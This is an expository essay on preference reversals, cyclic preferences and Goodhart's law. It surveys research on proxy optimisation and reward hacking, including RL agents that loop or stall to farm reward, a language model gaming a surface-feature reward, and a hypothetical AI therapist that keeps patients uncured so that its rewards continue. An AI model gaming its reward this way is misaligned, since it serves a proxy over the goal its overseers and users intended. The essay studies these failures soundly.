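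Reversals are good evidence against exponential discounting at a single rate, but they do not prove the hyperbolic formula. People tend to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and exponential discounting with a different rate for each reward can also produce a reversal. Suppose each day's delay takes 30% off the value of the 50 but only 25% off the value of the 100. On day 0 the 100 is worth 2.4 and the 50 is worth 1.4, but on day 10 the 100 is worth 42 and the 50 is worth 50.

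A stricter test is whether a formula can predict when a particular person will switch from preferring the larger, later reward to preferring the smaller, earlier one. The general hyperbolic formula values a reward at A/(1 + κD), where A is the amount, D is the delay and κ measures how steeply the person discounts. If a reward of 100 comes three days after a reward of 50, the formula predicts a switch 3 − 1/κ days before the 50 is due. That is two days if κ is 1 and one day if κ is 0.5. If κ is 1/3 or less, the person should never come to prefer the 50.

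Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, tested such predictions in a preregistered study of 107 participants, using hypothetical money. They first estimated each person's discount rates, separately for small and large rewards, from choices such as £550 now or £1,000 in a year. They then tailored questions to each person, offering £820 sooner or £1,000 later, with some delays at which a formula predicted a reversal and others at which it predicted none.

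Glautier and colleagues found little evidence that either hyperbolic or exponential formulas could predict when a person's preference would reverse. The hyperbolic formulas predicted reversals somewhat better, but the exponential ones generally fit the choices people had made more closely. Glautier and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Kable and Glimcher of choices where the hyperbolic formula predicted a reversal. Most participants did not change their preference, and those who did were as likely to become more patient as less patient.

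So reversals are common in experiments, but the simple formula predicts poorly when they happen. These tests also differ from everyday life. Glautier and colleagues asked each person about long and short delays within a session of about 15 minutes. They did not check whether someone who had planned to wait would change their mind as the day approached.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

If a person discounts as in the table, their behaviour also depends on whether they foresee the change. A naive person expects to keep to today's plan, while a sophisticated person predicts the reversal. Strotz drew this distinction in 1955, before these labels were in use, and called people who do not recognise the conflict "spendthrifts".

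Suppose that on day 0 the person can also choose 70 on day 12, but only by giving up the other two rewards for good. The 70 is worth 5.4 on day 0, which is more than the 50 is worth then but less than the 100 is. A naive person turns it down, expecting to wait for the 100, and then takes the 50 on day 10. A sophisticated person knows they would end up taking the 50, so they choose the 70. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The other strategy is precommitment, which means removing or penalising the options that would be tempting later.

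Consistent planning does not remove the conflict, and foresight can leave a person with less. Suppose someone can have 10 today, 18 tomorrow or 33 the day after. By the same formula, these are worth 10, 9 and 11 today. A naive person plans to wait for the 33 but takes the 18 tomorrow, because the 33 will then be worth only 16.5. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the 10 today, because the 18 is worth only 9 now.

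### Which ranking counts?

Abraham judges the results the same way throughout. Both at home and at the mountain, he thinks turning back is worse than never having left, so he has clearly lost something by setting out and turning back. But his preferences do not determine which step he should take. The person waiting for the 100 has a clear preference every day, but it changes, so they rank taking the 50 as a bad result on day 0 and as the best result on day 10.

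Strotz describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compares them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide each year's income, but each year the oldest dies and the next one takes over. Each cares about all the brothers but gives them different weights, so the family may have no single preference. In practice, Strotz would trust people to decide about their own future as long as the dates are not too close, which favours the ranking on day 0.

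The case for the earlier ranking is stronger when the same choice recurs. Andreou describes a woman who wants a decent retirement but spends each contribution on one more trivial indulgence, always planning to start saving next time. Whenever she looks ahead, she wants to save in the coming months. She prefers to spend a particular month's money only when she is about to get it.

Preferences can also change once an event is over. In another of Andreou's examples, Massimo cares more about future pleasures than past ones, and can have a long massage early or a shorter one later. If he takes the long one, there will be a time afterwards when he wishes he still had the shorter one to look forward to. If he regularly chooses the shorter one to avoid this, he gets less pleasure over his life. Here it is much less obvious that he should act on his earlier preference.

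Changing preferences can leave a person worse off by every day's ranking. Suppose someone with a ticket for the 50 pays a small fee on day 0 to exchange it for a ticket for the 100, then pays again on day 9 to change it back. They end up with their original ticket and less money. A sophisticated person would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first. Abraham cannot protect himself this way, because his preferences allow him either to go on or to turn back at the mountain, so he cannot use them to predict which he will do.

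## How optimising a proxy makes the true goal worse

The trouble for Alex, Abraham and the self-torturer lies in their own preferences. But a chooser with sound preferences can also do badly by optimising a proxy, because each step may be locally best as measured by the proxy while taking the chooser further from the true goal.

Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark was narrower than the popular version. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. His claim is about a correlation, which can collapse without the goal getting any worse.

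### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

In regressional Goodhart, picking the highest scores on an imperfect measure also selects for large errors. Suppose a test score is the sum of a pupil's understanding and the luck of the day, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Pupils who score 20 points above average owe, on average, only 10 of those points to understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it does little harm by itself. A higher score still means more understanding on average, so a school that picks the top scorers gets pupils whose understanding is closer to average than their scores are, but still higher than if it had picked at random.

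Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the proxy relates differently to the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A link between its readings and storm damage that holds in ordinary winds will then fail in the strongest ones.

In causal Goodhart, the chooser's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, someone may use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model could be exactly right before construction, but a large number of windmills will slow the wind and make it inaccurate.

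Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect it, and there were soon more cobras than before.

Several of these mechanisms often operate together. The authorities in the cobra story would have done better to do nothing, but the school does well to use its test. A proxy can therefore mislead people and still be worth pursuing, so we need to know what distinguishes the proxies worth pursuing from those that are not.

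### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy often measures only some of the things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The paper is about a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete objective, but the model applies to anyone who optimises such a proxy.

The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, and each feature has a lower bound. Every state has a cost, which rises with each feature and must stay within a limit, so beyond some point increasing one feature means reducing another. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and rises whenever one of those rises.

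In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The company puts only revenue and engagement in its proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. If no feature can go below 0, true utility is highest with 5 of each, at 20. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, where true utility is about 14.1.

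The omitted features always end up this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a state where the proxy is as high as it can be, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can be, but an omitted feature, such as diversity, is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce diversity slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on diversity, and the cost goes down.
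3. Use the saving to increase a feature that the proxy includes, such as revenue. Cost changes smoothly, so a small enough increase will stay within the limit.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, which contradicts the first step.

This proof does not use true utility, so the result holds however much the omitted features matter. It therefore does not show that optimising the proxy is bad. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the features cannot add up to more than 5, and the proxy is y alone. Full optimisation drives x to 0, but each unit of x given up allows another unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so true utility reaches its maximum of 10.

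The result also applies only to the end point of the optimisation, which someone who uses a proxy lightly may never get near. It does not show how long the omitted features take to fall, and it does not cover a proxy that includes every feature but gives them the wrong weights.

### When the true goal falls

To show that optimising a proxy is harmful, we therefore need a reason to think that minimising the omitted features is bad. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, looks for one, using an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

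2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone.

Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, which leaves some resources unused. An optimiser who gives up beauty only when there is no other way to increase happiness will pass through these states:

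| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, but true utility rises only until the spare resources run out, and then it falls. The trades also get worse, since giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness. True utility ends up lower than it started, so this is the strong form of the failure.

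If both features start at 2, true utility starts at 4. It rises to 6 when happiness reaches 4, then falls to 4.25, as in the last rows of the table. That final value is far from the best available but slightly better than doing nothing, so this is only the weak form.

Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it also raises true utility in some neighbourhood of the starting state. Happiness is locally valid when both features start at 3, as long as nobody gives up beauty needlessly. It can also be locally valid when there are no spare resources. At happiness 1 and beauty 4.17, for example, giving up a little beauty yields about nine times as much happiness. Pursuing happiness from there raises true utility from 5.17 to its maximum of 6.64, but pursuing it further lowers true utility to 4.25. A long record of success with a proxy therefore does not show that pursuing it further will help,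 which is why some remedies involve stopping early or changing the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which the harm has no limit. Neth calls it Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the states within the cost limit that have at least that much true utility form a closed and bounded set when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually runs out of resources or drops below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. For instance, if beauty could fall to −10, happiness could still not rise above 4.33, so true utility would end up at about −5.7.

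Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee a loss compared with the starting point. The example meets the condition, yet true utility goes up overall if both features start at 2, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 but ranks states as x + y does. Optimising happiness leads to the same corner, which is still worse than the state with 3 of each. But every state within the cost limit now has a utility above 0, no matter how low beauty falls, so the set of such states is unbounded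 and Compactness fails.

Neth suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has some omitted feature above its lower bound. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy cannot lead to a best state, because it drives every omitted feature to its lower bound. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

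Minimal Balance holds for both starting points in the example, because the best state has beauty at 3.32. Actual Balance holds only if both features start at 3, because true utility without beauty can be at most 4.25, which is less than the 6 at that starting point but more than the 4 at the other. Neither condition depends on exact amounts of utility. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best.

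Once we accept the theorem about omitted features, Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports, so the main question is where it holds. Neth's example is an academic department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. The department may gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers can make up for having no significance at all. This is convincing for a department that already does significant work, but less so for one whose work has very little significance to lose.

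A proxy that falls short of the best result may still be the sensible choice, since identifying and measuring the true goal can take a lot of resources. In Neth's example, the proxy leads to a result about 2.4 below the best one, so pursuing the true goal is worthwhile only if identifying and measuring it would lower the result by less than that.

### Errors that swamp the goal

A proxy can also fail because it contains errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a system with three possible outputs, where the proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant score.

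| Output | Frequency before optimisation | Acceptability | Irrelevant score | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the proxy correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88), and average acceptability is 0.74. But the third output has the highest proxy score, so a system that fully optimises the proxy produces only that output, and average acceptability falls to 0.4. The third output was so rare before optimisation that the proxy's error on it hardly affected the correlation.

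The damage from such errors depends on how common very large ones are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error, as people select a smaller and smaller fraction of the highest-scoring options. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare. The correlation between measure and goal among the selected options then shrinks towards zero, but very slowly, and stricter selection continues to improve the goal.

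The result is different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are not so rare. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, and someone considers only options that score at least 10. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, while one with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, options that need a larger error also tend to overshoot by more. If the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x⁴, the average overshoot is half the error needed, so the worst qualifying options score 15 on average and the best score 14.5. Among qualifying options, those with higher scores therefore tend to be worse.

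As selection becomes stricter in a case like this, the expected value of the goal first rises and then falls back to the average for all options, so the strictest selection does no better than picking at random. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure is instead an excellent guide among the highest scores, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme value of the goal than from a large error.

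El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the heavy-tailed cases. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply only to some kinds of error. If the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, selecting the top billionth still works well.

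The result can be much worse if the proxy's errors depend on the value of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Selecting more strictly on the proxy then makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every value of the goal.

Errors with a lighter tail can sometimes do more harm than errors with a heavier one. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal cannot fall below 0 and low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. Selecting by the measure drives the goal towards 0, and does so faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they depend on the goal. By their formula, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4 and the two a covariance of −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for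 each point gained on the measure. This cannot happen if the goal has a larger variance than the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real programs, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest measure can give a poor result even when the measure and the goal are highly correlated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies their results to general-purpose AI and adds that a trained system does not fully achieve even the proxy its developers trained it on.

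### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a policy from rewards for its actions. Researchers can train an agent on a proxy reward while tracking the true one, which makes reinforcement learning convenient for studying proxy failure.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, such as grids with a goal in one corner. For each one, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, collecting 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell once the pressure passed a certain point.

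The drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave less weight to future rewards. The number of states in the environment made no significant difference, which gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger ones.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. If we use these frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point in a region with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

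For example, a person might be walking in a walled field, where the true reward is how far north they get and the proxy is how far north-east. In the open field they walk north-east, which also takes them north. Then they reach a wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. They can now get further north-east only by following the wall east-south-east, which also takes them south, so the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls.

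Reaching a wall does not always do harm. If the wall ran east-north-east, following it would still take the walker north. If the wall stayed as it was but the proxy pointed almost due north, the walker would turn the other way along it and also continue north. But the region of policies has many sides, so the path may turn many times, and each turn may lead away from the true reward. The risk grows along the way because the proxy rises less per step on each stretch than on the one before. In Neth's example, the limit on resources acts like a curved wall, and true utility begins to fall as soon as the optimiser reaches it.

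The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, had not yet read the paper but called selecting rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". With many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, which makes a drop more likely. Karwowski and colleagues mixed the true reward into the proxies to get a wide range of angles between the two, but real proxies may have a quite different range. Their experiments show that the effect is common in environments like these, but they don't show that a fifth of real proxies fail.

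Even a very small error in a reward can stop an agent from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its final goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages roughly 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives the agent 0.2 for every step it spends in the intermediate state, which has no value in itself, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever.

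Researchers have found similar effects in language models. Karwowski and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained a language model to score well with a second model that had learned to imitate a "gold standard" reward. The gold-standard reward rose and then fell, but it fell less steeply when the second model was larger or had more training data. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but later the model moves towards unusual outputs and superficial features dominate the score.

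Optimising a proxy sometimes leaves the true reward roughly unchanged instead of lowering it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Anyone who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress, as they would have if the true reward had been falling.

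### When it is right to pursue only one goal

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a case in which the best policy is to put all one's effort into a single measure even though the true goal is uncertain. A robot stands in the middle of three squares, and each turn it can stay put or move one square. It earns 1 point for each turn it spends in its goal square, which is either the left one or the right one. The robot is 50.1% confident that the goal is the left square and 49.9% confident that it is the right, and it has no way to find out more. It does best to go left and stay there.

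The robot maximises expected value by staying on the left square, although ignoring the right square completely because of a tiny difference in confidence can look like proxy failure. A turn on the left has an expected value of 0.501 and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot gains nothing by dividing its time. If it kept walking back and forth, it would spend half its turns in the middle and average only 0.25. Armstrong points out that even someone who wanted the right square would agree to this policy if they had to decide before knowing which goal the robot would find more likely. If the right square turns out to be the true goal, the robot gets nothing, but this is bad luck, as it is when someone chooses the better lottery and ends up in Amsterdam.

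The policy is best partly because every turn in a square is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that after n turns in a square, the next is worth only 1/(log n + 1), which is about 0.18 after 100 turns, using natural logarithms. Armstrong shows that if the robot also discounts the future, it should return to both squares again and again. Much of what people value has diminishing returns too. Armstrong's example is that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun would be worse than one with both.

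The robot also has to weigh both goals, even though it ends up pursuing only one. Suppose there is another square where each turn is worth 0.7 if the left goal is the true one and 0.5 if the right goal is. A turn there has an expected value of 0.6, so the robot should go there. If it optimised only the more likely goal as a proxy, it would go to the left square, where a turn has an expected value of only 0.501.

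None of this helps if the true goal is missing from the robot's list, or if the robot gives it too little probability because the goal is complicated. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest problem to avoid. Rohin Shah adds in a comment that the example assumes the robot cannot learn more about the true goal. If it can, settling on one goal straight away is almost always worse.

Armstrong's case shows that ignoring a possible goal is not a mistake in itself, and neither is ignoring a feature. Suppose that in Neth's example each extra unit of happiness always took away one unit of beauty, so that the limit was x + y ≤ 5. Optimising happiness would still drive beauty to 0, but true utility would be 5, the maximum. The proxy did harm in the original example because each extra unit of happiness took away more beauty than the one before.

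## What cyclic preferences and proxy failure have in common

For both the self-torturer and the optimiser who gives up beauty for happiness, life improves and then gets worse, even though every step looks like a gain to the person taking it. Step-by-step failure may therefore be a form of Goodhart's law, with the standard for judging single steps as the proxy. A numerical example shows how far this is true.

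### Three people at the dial

The numbers in this example are invented. It is closer to Carlson's version of the puzzle than to Quinn's, because every turn of the dial adds some pain. One unit is worth $10,000. Setting n brings n units of money and n²/400 units of pain, so its true value is n − n²/400.

| Setting | Money | Pain | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
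| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 600 | 600 | 900 | −300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | −1,500 |

Turning the dial from n to n + 1 adds 1 unit of money and (2n + 1)/400 units of pain. The added pain is almost nothing at first and just under 5 units on the last turn. It first exceeds 1 unit on the turn from 200 to 201, so turns are worth taking only until the dial reaches 200.

Vera judges each setting by its true value. She turns the dial up 200 times and stops with 100 units, the most anyone can get. She does not need to plan ahead, because true value is a concave function of the setting.

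Sam cares about money and pain as Vera does, except that he ignores any difference in pain below 6 units, as the employer ignored small differences between job applicants. No single turn adds that much pain, so he goes all the way to 1,000. Yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, because he cannot ignore a difference of 2,500 units of pain. His preferences also contain much shorter loops. He prefers 701 to 700 and 702 to 701, but 700 to 702, because those two turns together add 2 units of money and about 7 of pain.

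Mona chooses by her bank balance. She also goes to 1,000, but she prefers 1,000 to 0 when asked directly. She ranks all 1,001 settings in a single order, so nobody could use a money pump against her. She would never find a fault in her choices by looking at her bank balance.

### Leaving out the pain

Sam and Mona make the same 1,000 choices, each based only on money. Pain builds up for both of them, because Mona leaves it out of her measure and Sam leaves it out of each comparison. Fully optimising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its lower bound, including, in this case, freedom from pain. Something that a person leaves out of every comparison is depleted in the same way, even if they care about it a great deal.

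Their standards are also appealing for similar reasons. For the first 200 turns, ignoring pain always gives the right answer. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that ignoring small differences saves effort, and that most situations in which people do it are not designed to exploit its weaknesses, so they conclude that it is not always irrational. A school could defend its use of test scores in much the same way.

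Whether Sam is optimising a proxy depends on how the term is defined. For Neth, a proxy is a function that gives each state a number based on only some of the features that matter. Mona has one, but no function fits Sam's choices, because they form a loop. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, in which a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting things according to an imperfect measure of it. The regulator need not be conscious, and it can select among plans or habits competing within one brain. Sam's failure seems to fit this definition, with the extra money from each turn as the measure.

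But a change that helps Sam may not help Mona. Sam would stop sooner if each turn moved the dial further, because the larger steps would make the pain too big for him to ignore. With two settings per turn instead of one, he would stop at 600, where the true value is −300. With five he would stop at 240, where the true value is 96, and with ten he would stop at 200, like Vera. Mona would go to 1,000 however far each turn moved the dial.

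### When planning ahead makes things worse

Suppose the turn from 150 to 151 costs $10,000 instead of paying $10,000, and everything else stays the same. Vera and Mona can either decide one turn at a time, as before, or compare all the settings at the start and go straight to the one they like best.

| | Vera: money less pain | Mona: money only |
|---|---|---|
| One turn at a time | Stops at 150, true value 93.75 | Stops at 150, true value 93.75 |
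| All settings at once | Chooses 200, true value 98 | Chooses 1,000, true value −1,502 |

Vera has the right goal, but if she decides one turn at a time, she refuses the turn that costs money and never reaches the better settings beyond it. Planning ahead gains her 4.25 units. It leaves Mona 1,595.75 units worse off, because a perfect plan takes her past the bad turn at 150, which had protected her by accident.

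Step-by-step failure can occur even with the right goal, and proxy failure can occur even with perfect planning, so neither is just a form of the other. Sam's case does not fit clearly into either category. His standard is right when the options are far apart but wrong when they are close together. Comparing all the settings at once would not give him an answer, because for every setting there is another that he prefers.

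In a looser sense, a bad measure lies behind many step-by-step failures. A chooser with a good memory and a consistent goal cannot go wrong if they value each step together with its best continuation, so if they do go wrong, they must have judged their steps in some other way. The shopper judged theirs by the sum left to pay, which we could call a proxy for the number of coins still needed. But Goodhart's law is about measures that get worse as people optimize them harder, and the shopper's measure gets better. If the shopper looks two coins ahead and still goes only by the sum left, they find the two 3s.

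### Is there a true value to miss?

The illustration assumes that every setting has a true value, which philosophers dispute. Defenders of rational cyclic preferences deny that a person's comparisons have to fit any such values. If they are right, 200 need not be the correct answer for Sam. He would differ from Vera in his preferences rather than in how careful he is, and there would be no true ranking for his choices to depart from.

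Voorhoeve and Binmore think that preferences like Sam's are an artefact of how the options are arranged, which leads people to undervalue the pain. They add that such preferences will change if someone describes the same options differently, for instance by asking what sum of money at 0 would be as good as each setting. This is a reason to doubt the preferences that doesn't assume transitivity. But a defender could reply that comparing two settings directly and pricing each of them against 0 are different questions, so it is unsurprising that their answers differ.

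Neth shows that the strong form of proxy failure can occur with only a quite limited ranking of states. Actual Balance, the condition that guarantees a result worse than the starting point, still makes sense if some pairs of states are incomparable.

Actual Balance also compares the starting point only with states where some omitted feature is at its lowest. The dial has only one state where freedom from pain is at its lowest, setting 1,000, and the self-torturer prefers setting 0 to it. That one comparison is enough to conclude that he ended up worse off, even if his preferences form a loop.

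A defender can still ask why this comparison should count for more than the thousand others, in which he preferred the higher setting. We cannot settle this with invented numbers, because they only describe someone for whom the question does not arise.

### Proxies for other proxies

The same difficulty arises even for people whose preferences seem orderly. In *nostalgebraist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala (2020) quotes a blogger of that name on what the post calls recursive Goodhart's law. To explain why a proxy does harm, we have to say that the results are worse by some standard, but any such standard, examined closely, has Goodhart problems of its own. An example in which a cautious strategy wins more money than an aggressive one seems to avoid this only because it treats money as the true target. The dial example seems to avoid it in the same way, by assuming that the dial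 has true values.

John and colleagues recount how French officials in Hanoi used a chain of such standards in 1902. The officials feared bubonic plague and wanted fewer rats, so they paid for dead ones. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead. People soon noticed tailless rats in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents began farming rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats, and the rat population surged. Counting live rats would have been a better measure than counting tails, but reducing the rat population was only a means of preventing plague.

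In the comments on Sotala's post, Brendan Long objected that a goal can be definite even if nobody can measure it. Wanting fewer cases of Covid-19 is a specific goal, even though a charity could lower the official count by making tests harder to get. Abram Demski replied that when people write down a "true goal" and a proxy for it, they have probably written down two proxies of different quality. Sotala added that fewer cases are probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths, and that anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for is likely to reach one that is not well defined.

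Long's point seems to be enough for most purposes. The payments for tails failed when judged by the rat population, whatever that population was itself a proxy for, so we can compare two proxies without reaching the end of the chain. The end matters more if it consists of preferences that conflict with each other. David Manheim, who helped draw up the list of four Goodhart mechanisms, commented that such cases are not really Goodhart's law. He imagined a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. The child will throw a tantrum whatever they buy, and choosing a better measure would not prevent it.

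If Manheim is right, Sam's problem depends on what he would think of Vera's ranking. If he would accept her ranking as what he wanted all along, his rule for comparing settings was a poor proxy for it. If he would reject her ranking and keep all his preferences, he is more like the child.

### When a means becomes an end

Treating a subgoal as a proxy also raises the question of when pursuing the subgoal for its own sake does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy examine this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a model of three states. The agent waits in a common state, where its reward is 0. At each step it has a small chance ε of reaching an intermediate state, where its reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, which brings a large reward M, and then return to the common state. Or it can stay in the intermediate state and receive −1 at every step, which is the worst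 possible result.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves on waits 15 steps on average, then spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step.

The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, above this average. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0.

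| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is only one step away. A proxy conflates the two if it is a mixture of the form

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is greater than 0. If β is 0.2, the proxy gives the agent about 2.55 for each step in the intermediate state. Continuing to the goal and starting again yields only about 1.31 per step, so the agent stays in the intermediate state forever and loses 1 per step in true reward. If β is 0.1, it still moves on. The tipping point is at about 0.13.

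A larger goal that is harder to reach again makes the agent much more sensitive to this error. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the tipping point falls to about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that if β stays above some fixed level, however small, the agent will remain in the intermediate state when M is large enough and ε small enough.

Bellman's method also judges a step by the value of the state it leads to, but it counts that value once, as reward still to come. The proxy gives the agent part of that value as reward at every step it spends in the state, so the agent keeps accumulating reward for a goal it never reaches. A measure that correctly judges a single step can therefore produce bad results when an agent maximises its total over many steps.

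People can easily cause this confusion by accident. Designers often train an agent on a reward function learned from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure. The usual method assumes that a person is indifferent between two clips if the robot reaches the treasure in neither. But most people would choose the clip in which it gets closer, and the method then treats getting closer as rewarding in itself.

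Suppose people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Suppose also that each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward is then the value plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β equal to 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

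Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to the longer periods that would cure the disorder, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

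Rewarding a means is not always this harmful. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make it dangerous: the agent cannot return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some state with high value but a reward well below average. The top of the ladder meets the second condition because the agent can stay there indefinitely. But their theorem covers only the three-state model, and they leave a more general result to future work.

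### Gains from going in a circle

The agent on the ladder plans perfectly and has transitive preferences, so it is in Mona's position rather than Sam's. But its reward, like cyclic preferences, lets it count a gain each time it goes round a loop. The loop here is the shortest possible one, since the agent just stays where it is.

Marklund and colleagues mention a longer loop, from a 1998 study by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. An agent learning to steer a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to a goal, and learned to ride in circles without ever arriving. It earned reward when it approached the goal and lost none when it moved away, so every lap seemed to make it better off. Alex makes a similar error. Each of his three trades looks like an improvement, but together they bring him back to the computer he started with.

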